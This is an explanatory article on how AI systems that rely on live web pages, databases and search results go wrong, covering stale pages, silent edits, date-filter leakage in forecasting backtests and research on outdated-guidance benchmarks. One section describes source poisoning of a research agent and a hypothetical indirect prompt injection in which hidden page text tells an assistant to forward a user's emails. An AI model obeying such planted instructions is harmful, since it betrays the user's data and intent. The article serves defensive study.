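# Risks of treating live external sources as ground truth in AI pipelines

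## How AI systems use live sources and four ways this goes wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a fixed collection of text that can go out of date. Many products therefore also read web pages, databases, price feeds or software manuals while they work on a request. A live source is material like this that is outside the system's control, that the system reads at the time of use, and that somebody may change afterwards. A system treats a live source as ground truth when it accepts the contents as correct without checking them against anything else. This often works well. When it fails, the model may have done nothing unusual, and the reader still sees a fluent answer with a citation.

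### Why systems read live sources

A model's own knowledge ends where its training data ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as "frozen snapshots" of world knowledge. That knowledge is already out of date on the day a model is released. Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and training data that stops in June. Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for the later Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. If someone asks Fable 5.2 in December about an event in September, its training data will contain nothing useful.

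The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a request and gives them to the model along with the request. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a question about an actor's age. If the actor died recently, the Wikipedia entry in the training data is out of date, and the model is more likely to answer correctly when given the current entry. Retrieval also supplies citations, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) lists the ability to check an answer against its source documents as a main advantage of RAG. Some organisations also require answers to come from a source they have designated as ground truth, such as a compliance portal or an internal wiki.

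The gain in accuracy from web search is large. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, with and without web search. Search helped all thirteen. The best result came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, which rose from 48.6% correct to 70.1% but still got about three questions in ten wrong.

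### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the UK minimum wage for a 30-year-old. The user controls little beyond the wording of the question. The model either answers from memory or writes a search query. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, Claude searches for information such as current prices and rates, but answers directly when asked about matters such as established facts. The developer who builds the product can make the model search more or less readily and can cap the number of searches. If the model writes a poor query, the error starts there. For example, a query containing "2025" will tend to return the 2025 rate, even if it has since changed.

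The AI company, or a search firm it works with, then runs the query against an index of the web and ranks the results. An old page with many links to it may outrank a new one. The developer can restrict the search to certain sites, but neither the developer nor the AI company controls what publishers put on them.

Next the software fetches the page, but the copy it gets may not be current. OpenAI's *Web search* tool fetches live content unless the developer limits it to stored results. *Web Search* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reads by default from a snapshot of web content stored in Amazon's own systems. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* keeps copies of pages to avoid repeated requests, and the documentation warns that the text may not match the latest version at the address. So although the publisher controls the page, the tool's operator controls which copy of it the model gets.

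*Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), a post from the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes a case of this from July 2026. Claude told the writer that the size limit for a table in the chat program Slack was 101 rows, and linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation. ChatGPT gave 201, which matched what the writer found on the page. The writer switched models and repeated the research, but got 101 each time. The writer attributed the error to a stored copy of the page. That fits Anthropic's warning, but the writer inferred it from the documentation, and the post has no record of the text Claude received.

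After the fetch, software converts the page or PDF to plain text and loses some of the content. Anthropic's fetch tool cannot handle pages that a browser assembles with JavaScript, so a wage table drawn by a script would never reach the model. The tool also cuts off any document longer than a limit the developer sets.

Passage selection trims the text further. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design, in which software splits documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and passes on the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Anthropic's newer search tool has Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text the model works from. The developer chooses the method, and either one can keep a figure but drop the sentence that gives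 the date from which it applies.

The model now has the question and the surviving passages, and its training by the AI company determines how it uses them. Most wrong answers seem to arise at this stage. Hu and colleagues examined the failures of the two best systems in their test. They checked whether the search had found the documents containing the answer, then reran each model with only those documents and again with the other search results mixed in. In the most common failure, the model answered correctly from the right documents alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were added. Wang and colleagues also cite benchmark tests in which models relied on retrieved text whether or not it was correct.

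The final answer includes links, but these are only a partial record of what the model read. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, and a developer has to request the full list. Anthropic attaches up to 150 characters of quoted text to each search citation. A link opens the current version of a page, which may differ from the version the model read, and only a stored copy or similar record can show whether it does.

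### Four failures

**Staleness** means that a source's content was once correct but no longer applies. For example, a page gives the adult minimum wage as £12.21 an hour, which was right until the end of March 2026. An assistant reads the page in May and quotes a wage that is 50p too low.

**A silent edit** is a change that the publisher does not announce, log or mark with a new version. For example, a software company might lower a limit in its manual from 100 requests a minute to 60 without updating the date at the top. An assistant that read the manual before the edit and another that read it after would give different answers with identical citations.

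**Source poisoning** means planting false or slanted content in a source so that AI systems repeat it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added one sentence praising an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search-result text of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The AI system's report then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

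**Indirect prompt injection** means placing instructions in material an AI system will read, so that the system obeys them instead of its user. For example, a shop's page about printers might contain white text on a white background that instructs any AI assistant to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. If a user asks an assistant with access to their inbox to compare printers, the assistant could read that text and send the emails.

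Staleness and silent edits can cause errors without an attacker. A publisher may forget to update an old page, or improve a page by correcting a mistake without announcing it. Even careful researchers can miss these changes. When Hu and colleagues audited the answer keys of the tests they had drawn on, 76% of the errors were answers that had changed since they were recorded. In another 10%, the cited page no longer supported the answer.

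Poisoning and injection do need someone with a motive, and they act on different parts of the system. Poisoning supplies false facts. The Sol Azteca sentence told diners to choose the restaurant but gave the AI system no commands, so a model that ignored every command hidden in a web page could still have repeated it as a tip. The researchers altered the search results on their own machines and changed nothing on Reddit itself. Injection supplies commands, which the printer page could do even if every factual statement on it were true.

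The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that commands in a web page can work because a language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whether that came from the user or from a stranger's website. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can pass in a user's input in a form that will never be run as an instruction. The agency thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully close this gap, so developers rely partly on training. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to treat instructions inside search results and documents as information, not orders. This training can make models obey such instructions less often, but it does not give them a separate channel for data.

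### Which date counts

Pages and tools supply several dates, and systems mix them up. *National Minimum Wage increases announced* (Chapman, 2025), a short notice that the law firm DLA Piper published on 26 November 2025, reported that the rate for workers aged 21 and over would rise from £12.21 to £12.71. The new rate applied from 1 April 2026, according to the announcement by the Low Pay Commission, the independent body that advises the government on the minimum wage. The day a system reads the notice is a third date.

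If a system had fetched the notice of the £12.71 minimum wage on 10 January 2026, the page would have been recent and accurate, but the correct answer to "what is the minimum wage?" was still £12.21. By 1 May, the same unchanged page supported the answer £12.71. The user needs to know the validity interval, the period during which a statement, rule or recommendation applies. The notice gives only the start of that interval, because the end depends on a later government decision.

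Official titles can also mislead. The government page *Minimum wage rates for 2026* lists rates that did not apply for the first three months of 2026. A rule of trusting the newest page also fails. On 1 April 2026, the day the £12.71 rate came into force, the commission published *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026), with estimates for the 2027 rate, which had not yet been set. A system that preferred the latest official figure could have picked up one of those estimates.

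The tools do little to distinguish these dates. Anthropic's search results include a field for when the site was last updated, and its fetch tool records when it retrieved the content, but neither has a field for when a statement applies. The model has to infer that from the page's wording, or from whatever part of it remains after extraction and selection.

Models use the dates they get, sometimes too readily. When Hu and colleagues swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. Publishers can cause a similar error by putting today's date on an old article, which some do to attract clicks.

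### What deference to an authoritative source assumes

A common response to these problems is to find an official source and trust it. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample search about the diabetes drug semaglutide that allows only five sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic's constitution similarly suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

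There is a good case for this. Users cannot check everything, and an official page is usually a better guide than a model's memory, which is out of date by design. If the model's memory gives a minimum wage of £12.21 and the government's page gives £12.71, a model that overruled the page would defeat the purpose of looking the figure up. There is also experimental support. When Hu and colleagues mixed false and misdated articles into the documents, GPT-5.4-mini answered 43.1% of questions correctly with web addresses visible and 34.0% with them hidden, although the test made this easy by giving the false articles names like "totally-real-news.info".

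Relying on site names also causes errors when the name misleads. Swapping the site names of the genuine and false documents, without changing their text, cut accuracy by 23.6 points, about three times the effect of swapping dates. A trusted name is a useful cue, but relying on it means assuming several separate facts about the page, any of which may be untrue.

One assumption is that the publisher is right. Wang and colleagues observe that most RAG methods assume outside knowledge is reliable without checking it further, and they point to fraudulent papers in PubMed, the main database of medical research. PubMed is one of the five sites in OpenAI's sample. Plain mistakes are presumably more common than fraud. A copy of *National Minimum Wage and National Living Wage*, a guide on Northern Ireland's official business-advice site, gave £12.21 as "the current rate" for the period from 1 April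 2024 to 31 March 2025. That rate was actually in force until April 2026, so someone had paired one year's figure with another year's dates.

Deferring to a live source also means assuming that the publisher approved the page's current text. A list of permitted sites restricts which addresses a system can use, but it does not detect when an intruder, a careless employee or a faulty update has replaced the approved text. On sites that the public can edit, text can appear without any approval. This matters because research agents, which run many searches and write up the results, often return to the same few editable pages.

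Relying on a live source also assumes that the page still applies. The Slack documentation was official, and the older text that led Claude to answer "101 rows" presumably was too. The publisher had replaced that text, but the assistant kept citing the correct address. A model's memory is a poor safeguard against this, because a stale page may match what the model learned in training, while a correct new figure conflicts with it just as a false one does.

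## Outdated guidance that overrides correct answers

An outdated page can mislead a model even when the model learned the correct answer in training. For four decades, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and a recent model's training may cover the ruling. If a search then returns a 2019 legal guide that describes deference as settled law, the model has to choose between the correct answer it learned and a genuine document that was accurate when written.

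In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often models follow an outdated document over a correct answer. They use "poisoning" to describe the document's effect on the answer. Unlike in deliberate poisoning attacks, nobody has planted anything.

### A benchmark of reversals

The benchmark contains 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance or law changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. The researchers' main legal example is *Chevron*. Doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed the recommendation.

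Each item has a question, a current answer, an old answer and two documents, one supporting each answer. Each document is a single line with a year and a recommendation. The researchers derived these lines from dated official sources, though their software could archive only 39 of the 87 medical source pages.

The researchers first tested twelve models on medical questions without giving them any documents. Most scored at or near 100% on guidance reversals that had settled years earlier, and lower on recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the older reversals and 87% on the recent ones, while GPT-4o scored 100% and 76%. Switching off retrieval would therefore not solve the problem.

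The poisoning rate counts only the damage that a document does:

poisoning rate = correct unaided answers that turn wrong after the model reads an outdated document ÷ all correct unaided answers

Suppose a model gets 16 of 20 questions right unaided. It then answers them again with an outdated document attached to each, and gets 6 of those 16 wrong. The poisoning rate is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. The four questions it missed at the start do not count, because those answers were already wrong. An answer too vague to classify counts as wrong.

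### What one old document does

Ahmed and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In the neutral version, the prompt gave the old recommendation under a plain header with its year, and no advice on whether to trust it. On medical questions, Llama abandoned 30% of its 53 correct answers and Qwen 37% of its 51. Adding an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

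Labeling the old document "most current", without any instruction, raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, but Llama's only from 30% to 34%. Outside medicine, the neutral rates ranged from 15% for Llama on platform policy to 44% for Qwen on law.

To compare the four fields, Ahmed and colleagues used the "most current" label together with the instruction and added a larger version of each model. The table gives the resulting poisoning rates.

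| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Size gave no consistent protection. The larger Llama lost more answers than the smaller one in medicine and fewer in software.

This test is harsh because the prompt presents an old document as the newest one and tells the model to overrule its own knowledge. A model that complies is doing what the developer asked. A developer who treats one source as ground truth may well write such an instruction. For a product without that instruction, the neutral rates are a better guide.

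High accuracy without the document did not help much either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of the questions correctly unaided, depending on the field, but lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%) after reading one outdated document. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Those three samples are small and give only a rough idea of the risk, with confidence intervals running from about 3% to 40%. GPT-5.5 was probably told to follow the document, and if so, the medical figure overstates the risk under a neutral prompt.

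Ahmed and colleagues repeated the medical test on six Qwen and Llama models, replacing the old document with the current one. The models correctly answered 97–100% of the questions they had missed without a document, and none of their correct answers became wrong. They followed both current and outdated documents, so retrieval helps only if it finds a current one.

Recognising old guidance did not always stop a model from using it. In a separate test, the researchers gave the two small models the date of each medical recommendation and the date of the question, and asked them to label the recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, yet when instructed to follow the document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded, so it was not good at telling old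 guidance from current guidance.

### The same document on two dates

The old and current documents contain different recommendations, so a model might follow one for reasons unrelated to time. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals with a clear official end date and, for each one, showed the model the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question. In the *Chevron* case, a guide from 2019 supports the right answer to a question dated 2022 and the wrong answer to one dated 2025.

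In each of 50 cases, the model had to pick the old answer or the new one. A model that handled time perfectly would always pick the old answer at the earlier date and the new answer at the later date. With dates alone, Qwen-72B made this switch in 6 cases and Llama-70B in 7.

The researchers then added the date the guidance stopped applying. Qwen-72B now switched in all 50 cases. Llama-70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in 50 when it was in a small table. The two small models improved less. Their share of old answers fell by at most 42 percentage points between the two dates, where a perfect score would be 100.

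The poor result with dates alone is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a model cannot tell from the year of a guide and the date of a question whether the law changed in between. To answer correctly, it has to remember the reversal and roughly when it happened. With a stated end date, it only has to compare two dates. The experiment is good evidence that large models can apply an end date and that a publication date is a poor substitute for one.

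Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal workings of the two large models to check that the date itself was driving the answer. They ran up to 20 questions per model twice, once with a date on which the guidance still applied and once with a later date. They then copied only the model's internal numbers for the question's date from the first run into the second. This also transferred the preference for the old answer. Copying the numbers around the document's date, which was the same in both runs, had almost no effect.

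At the first layer, this copying is close to retyping the date, so an almost complete transfer there is unsurprising. The later layers are more informative. There, attention, which moves information between words, carried the effect first. The same attention components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and plain numbers. The models therefore seem to use a general ability to compare things when they handle an end date, at least in this simple task with two possible answers.

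### When the current document is there too

The main poisoning test supplied one old document and nothing to contradict it, but a real search usually returns several pages. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that including a correct document with the bad ones makes a large difference.

Hu and colleagues found that models using live search made mistakes when pages conflicted, and they also ran a controlled test with fixed sets of pages. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right pages alone and 64.6% when the researchers added outdated pages. In a smaller test, adding 20 outdated pages instead of 5 made no significant difference. Pages on a similar topic that answered a slightly different question lowered accuracy more. Adding a mixture of those and outdated pages reduced it to 55.6%.

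Of the GPT-5.4 failures in live search that the researchers reviewed, 88.9% involved an error in using the evidence and 27.8% involved an error in finding it, and some involved both.

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested what happens when a document collection decays. They gave five models 700 multiple-choice exam questions and a collection of 182,546 short documents. For each question in the underlying exam, the collection held one correct document and about twelve that a language model had corrupted. Some corrupted versions asserted a false answer, while others contained a mistyped number or irrelevant filler.

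Llama 3.1 8B scored 98.6% with correct documents, 42.3% with no documents, and about 27% when every retrieved document contained a plausible false answer. Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% without documents to about 30% with false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 started lower than Qwen, at 78.6%, but fell only to about 75%. As with GPT-5.5, a model's score without documents was a poor predictor of how well it would resist false ones.

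The results were much better when the search drew on the whole collection. Llama scored 74.7% and Opus 95.0%, even though about 79% of the retrieved text was corrupt. The 79% overstates the danger because it includes the typing errors and filler, which did little damage when tested separately. Even so, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower than they did without retrieval.

Yang and colleagues intend the false answers to represent stale content, among other errors, but the match is loose. Real outdated advice could be harder for a model to reject than a false answer a program has just invented, because the model may have seen the advice many times in training, from the years when it was correct.

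Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 newer models on 1,709 genuine changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave each model the earlier recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but included every important detail in only 77.9%. A model might, for example, adopt a new treatment but leave out the limit on which patients should receive it.

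Two physicians reviewed 300 answers and judged 144 of them incomplete, including 61 that they found clinically wrong. Telling the small model Qwen3-4B to give priority to the new evidence cut the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 both to extract the revisions and to mark the answers, which could have introduced shared errors, although its marks mostly agreed with the physicians'.

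Together, the tests suggest that a capable model given both old and new guidance will usually notice the change. The high poisoning rates occurred when a model saw only the old version. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear how much better the current models do in that situation.

### Why a search may find only the old version

A search can easily return the old document without the new one. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a widely used software library, is still unpatched. The original warning names the software, describes the flaw and states that no fix exists, so it matches the question almost word for word. The later release note only lists a fix in version 4.17.12. A search by similarity of meaning ranked that note 420th out of 2,300 documents.

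Bacellar tested this kind of search on three sets of real records, checking whether the top five results included the document that now governs the matter. They did for 17% of Supreme Court cases later overturned, 27% of security advisories and 6% of US drug records. The errors carried over into answers. GPT-4o-mini, using this search, said that a security flaw had no patch in 39% of cases where one existed.

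Results improved a great deal when the software, after finding the relevant document, searched again for later documents about the same case, drug or flaw that could override it. Success rates rose to 93% for court cases, 98% for advisories and 77% for drug records, and GPT-4o-mini's false statements fell to 16%. The second search works best where records carry identifiers, such as a drug's name or a flaw's official number. Results from a general web search often lack them.

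Agents that keep notes face a similar problem. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stores successive versions of facts, such as a cyclist's former and current teams, and asks for the current one. Both versions name the cyclist, so their similarity to the question doesn't show which is current. A similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions.

### Favouring newer documents

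An obvious remedy is to rank newer documents higher. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, software that reorders search results before the model sees them. It gave each document a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier guidance

Each document's score is the average of its similarity and its recency, which runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose the collection covers 2005 to 2025. An old guide from 2015 with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A new guide from 2025 with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 and comes first. If somebody has swapped the two dates, the old guide scores 0.95 and the new one 0.60.

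With accurate dates, the re-ranker cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests of Qwen-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine. Three of the four improvements were statistically significant. Poisoning rates were still 53% to 61%, although these seem to cover every question, including ones the model would have missed unaided. When dates were missing, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the tests and rose slightly in the other. When dates were wrong, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields and did worse than a plain similarity search.

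Re-ranking results by date does not always improve a model's answers. When Hu and colleagues re-ranked pages by relevance and date in the sets that included outdated ones, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 62.5%. In Murshed's test, sorting the two best matches by date put the current fact first for 92.5% of questions. But the old fact almost always stayed among the top five results, and one of the two models that read those results did worse than with the unsorted ones.

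Outdated statements below the top result can affect a model's accuracy even when the top result stays the same. Murshed compared two retrieval methods that returned the same first statement for every question but differed in whether old versions filled the remaining places. When the statements carried no dates, accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 points for one reading model and 65.6 for the other. Ranking old versions lower therefore doesn't have the same effect as removing them.

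Language models also have their own bias towards newer dates. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes an experiment that used seven models as re-rankers. Adding an artificial date to a passage, with no other change, shifted the rankings, and all seven models favoured passages with newer dates.

The newest document is not always the right one, even when its date is accurate. A student's notes from 2025 might still describe *Chevron* as good law, but the 2024 Supreme Court decision that overruled *Chevron* is more authoritative. A newer page may also answer a different question. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about the most Album of the Year wins, a record that sound engineers hold. A 2026 page about Taylor Swift's record among artists is newer and accurate but does not answer that question.

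A new edition of a guideline can also repeat old guidance as history. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from the European urology guidelines. The 2024 edition advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for a form of bladder and urinary tract cancer. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug's US approval for that use was withdrawn, but still described the treatment's history. A system that retrieves only the historical passage from the 2025 edition could still recommend the drug.

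Finally, old statements can reappear after newer ones. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) considers a memory that records value A, then B, then A again. The setting may have changed back, or the agent may have reread an old file. Both cases produce the same sequence, so no rule that looks only at values and the order of mentions can get both right.

Yadav tested this on 130 changes taken from software fixes. A memory that treated each new statement as an update was 98.5% accurate at first, but accuracy fell to 10.8% after it reread the old statements. A rule against restoring retired values raised accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also ignore a genuine return to an old setting. The logical point does not depend on these numbers, which come from a small study that used one local model to answer and a related one to grade the answers, and that tested the rule on the cases that had prompted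 it.

### Recording when guidance applies

Since large models used a stated end date so well, it makes sense to store one with each fact. *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026) presents a system that breaks documents into single facts and gives each a validity interval. The system removes facts that do not apply on the date of the question before it ranks the rest. Compared with ordinary retrieval, this raised accuracy on time-dependent questions by about 9 percentage points and reduced conflicts in the retrieved material by 55%.

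Finding the dates is the hard part. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, notes that most text collections rarely give the period in which a fact holds. That system treats a fact with no stated period as always valid, and relies mainly on document order to decide which statements replace earlier ones. Zerhoudi and colleagues use the document's date if the text gives no start date, and leave the end date open.

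NuggetIndex can close an open interval later, but its rules involve guesses. If a sentence disappears from a Wikipedia article, the system records the fact as having stopped being true then, although an editor may have removed a statement that was never true. If a newer fact contradicts an older one, the system generally requires two independent sources before it retires the old fact. This guards against a single mistaken page but could also delay a real change that only one official notice has announced.

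*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal retrieval system should record both the period when a rule is in effect and the period when the official information system had it on record. Suppose a court overturns a precedent on a Friday and the official database records this the following Tuesday. A memo that relied on the database on Monday was wrong about the law but matched the record available that day, and a single date range cannot represent both facts.

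Most guidance has no known end date when it is published. Nobody writing a guide to *Chevron* in 2019 could have marked it "valid until 2024". A person or program has to add that date after the law changes, and attach it to every copy that a system might retrieve. Until then, a system that leaves the end date open will treat the old guide as current.

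## Web pages updated after their stated date in tests of AI forecasters

An old page can be mistaken for current guidance, as the 2019 guide to *Chevron* was. A page with an old date can also contain newer text, which causes problems for anyone who needs to know what was public at an earlier time, including researchers who test how well AI systems predict events.

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they ask a model about an event whose outcome they already know and let it read only what existed before a cutoff date. They can then score the forecast immediately. For example, a researcher in 2026 might ask whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and allow only pages from before November 2021.

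Researchers usually enforce the cutoff with a search engine's date filter. Adding "before:2021-11-11" to a Google search, for example, should limit the results to pages from before that day. They then treat the search engine's date as ground truth for everything on the page.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warned that relying on date-limited searches is unsafe. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize. The paper gave only a handful of examples, so it could not show how common the problem was.

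### How often date filters fail

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages, using the day the question opened as the cutoff date. They gathered 38,879 pages through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

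OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b then read each page, along with the question and its correct answer, and scored the page from 0 to 4. A 3 meant that later information on the page gave a major clue, and a 4 meant that it gave away the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
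| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A question counts as leaky if even one of its hundred or so pages leaks. A forecaster that opened only five pages might miss the one with the answer, although a good searcher looks for that kind of page.

The model's scores are fairly reliable. Two people labelled 134 of the pages, and the model matched their labels exactly on 76.1%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For long pages, the model received only the passages that seemed most relevant, so it may have missed some leaks.

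About 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 and 2022 cutoffs contained information from after the cutoff, compared with 26.6% for 2025. Publishers had had more time to change the older pages, which would explain the difference.

Date-filtered searches can reveal outcomes even when the cutoff is recent. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) followed 150 questions from prediction markets, sites where people bet on future events. Collection began in mid-September 2026, and the questions were due to close within two weeks. After the markets settled, the researchers repeated their earlier searches with date filters on. For up to 92% of the questions, the results revealed the outcome almost explicitly.

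### How later facts get past the filter

Many publishers update pages without changing the original date. For the North Korea question, the filter returned a missile-tracking database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.

The rest of a page can also change while the article stays the same. One result for the same question was a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing from after the cutoff. But a box of related articles on the page included a snippet about a North Korean intercontinental missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.

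Some pages give the wrong date. One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. The filter returned a page that was marked as last updated in 2020 but listed Finland as having joined in 2023. Software that double-checks results by reading the date on the page would have accepted it.

A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no war. The timeline's web address contains "2025/06". El Lahib and colleagues never scored an omission above 3, so such cases are not counted in the 41% and 55% of questions with a page that gave the answer.

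Paleka and colleagues also describe how search rankings can hint at later events even when every page is as old as its stated date, so checking each page's text would not catch the problem. Google ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what has happened since. When they searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. This effect is harder to prove than a change to a page, because nobody has the results that Google would have given in 2018.

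### What leaks do to a score

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

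El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ends. They varied which Google search results it could read.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Score 0 (clean) | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Score 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model did barely better than a constant guess of 50% with clean pages, but its error score fell by more than half with strongly leaking ones. It did slightly worse with only the pages that gave the answer than with all the strongly leaking pages. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the additional clues helped it avoid misreading a single page.

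The gap between 0.242 and 0.108 does not measure how much leaks have inflated published scores. The researchers chose these 93 questions because at least one page gave away the answer, which was true of only 41% of the questions they searched on Google. They also gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas in an ordinary backtest a forecaster would have to find them among many pages without leaks.

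Using gpt-oss-120b as both judge and forecaster could also have widened the gap. If the model wrongly took an ambiguous page to confirm the correct answer when judging, it might misread the page the same way when forecasting. Its forecast would then improve, and the researchers would attribute the improvement to a leak that was not there.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, estimates that about 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information. The developers tried discarding suspect forecasts and, separately, assuming that the system had no skill on suspect questions. They concluded that leaks had not materially affected its performance. The leak rate is not directly comparable with the 33% in the Google audit, which includes later information with no bearing on the question. But the findings do suggest that the damage from leaks varies a lot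 between tests.

### Asking about the future

Several public benchmarks use only questions whose outcomes are still unknown, so that no web page can reveal the answers. Researchers then have to wait for each result, and systems tested at different times answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. If a benchmark takes its answers from a prediction market, it will also mark forecasts against the wrong answer whenever the market settles a bet incorrectly.

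ForecastGym is designed to keep the advantages of both methods. While its questions were open, Tao and colleagues recorded the results from four search services every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they replayed these records to different models. A result recorded on 20 September cannot describe something that happened on 25 September, whatever date the page gives.

The records also let the researchers change one thing at a time. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. In a live contest where every entrant runs its own searches, an entrant's ranking may therefore depend as much on its choice of search service as on its model.

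The forecasters in ForecastGym can read only what someone else's queries found and cannot run better searches of their own. Once a new model's training data covers September 2026, that data may also contain the answers.

### Storing the pages in advance

Other benchmarks store a large collection of pages and let the forecaster search it freely. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) presents an early one, built at FutureSearch, which develops forecasting agents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 stored pages for each. FutureSearch says the third edition has 2,386 questions.

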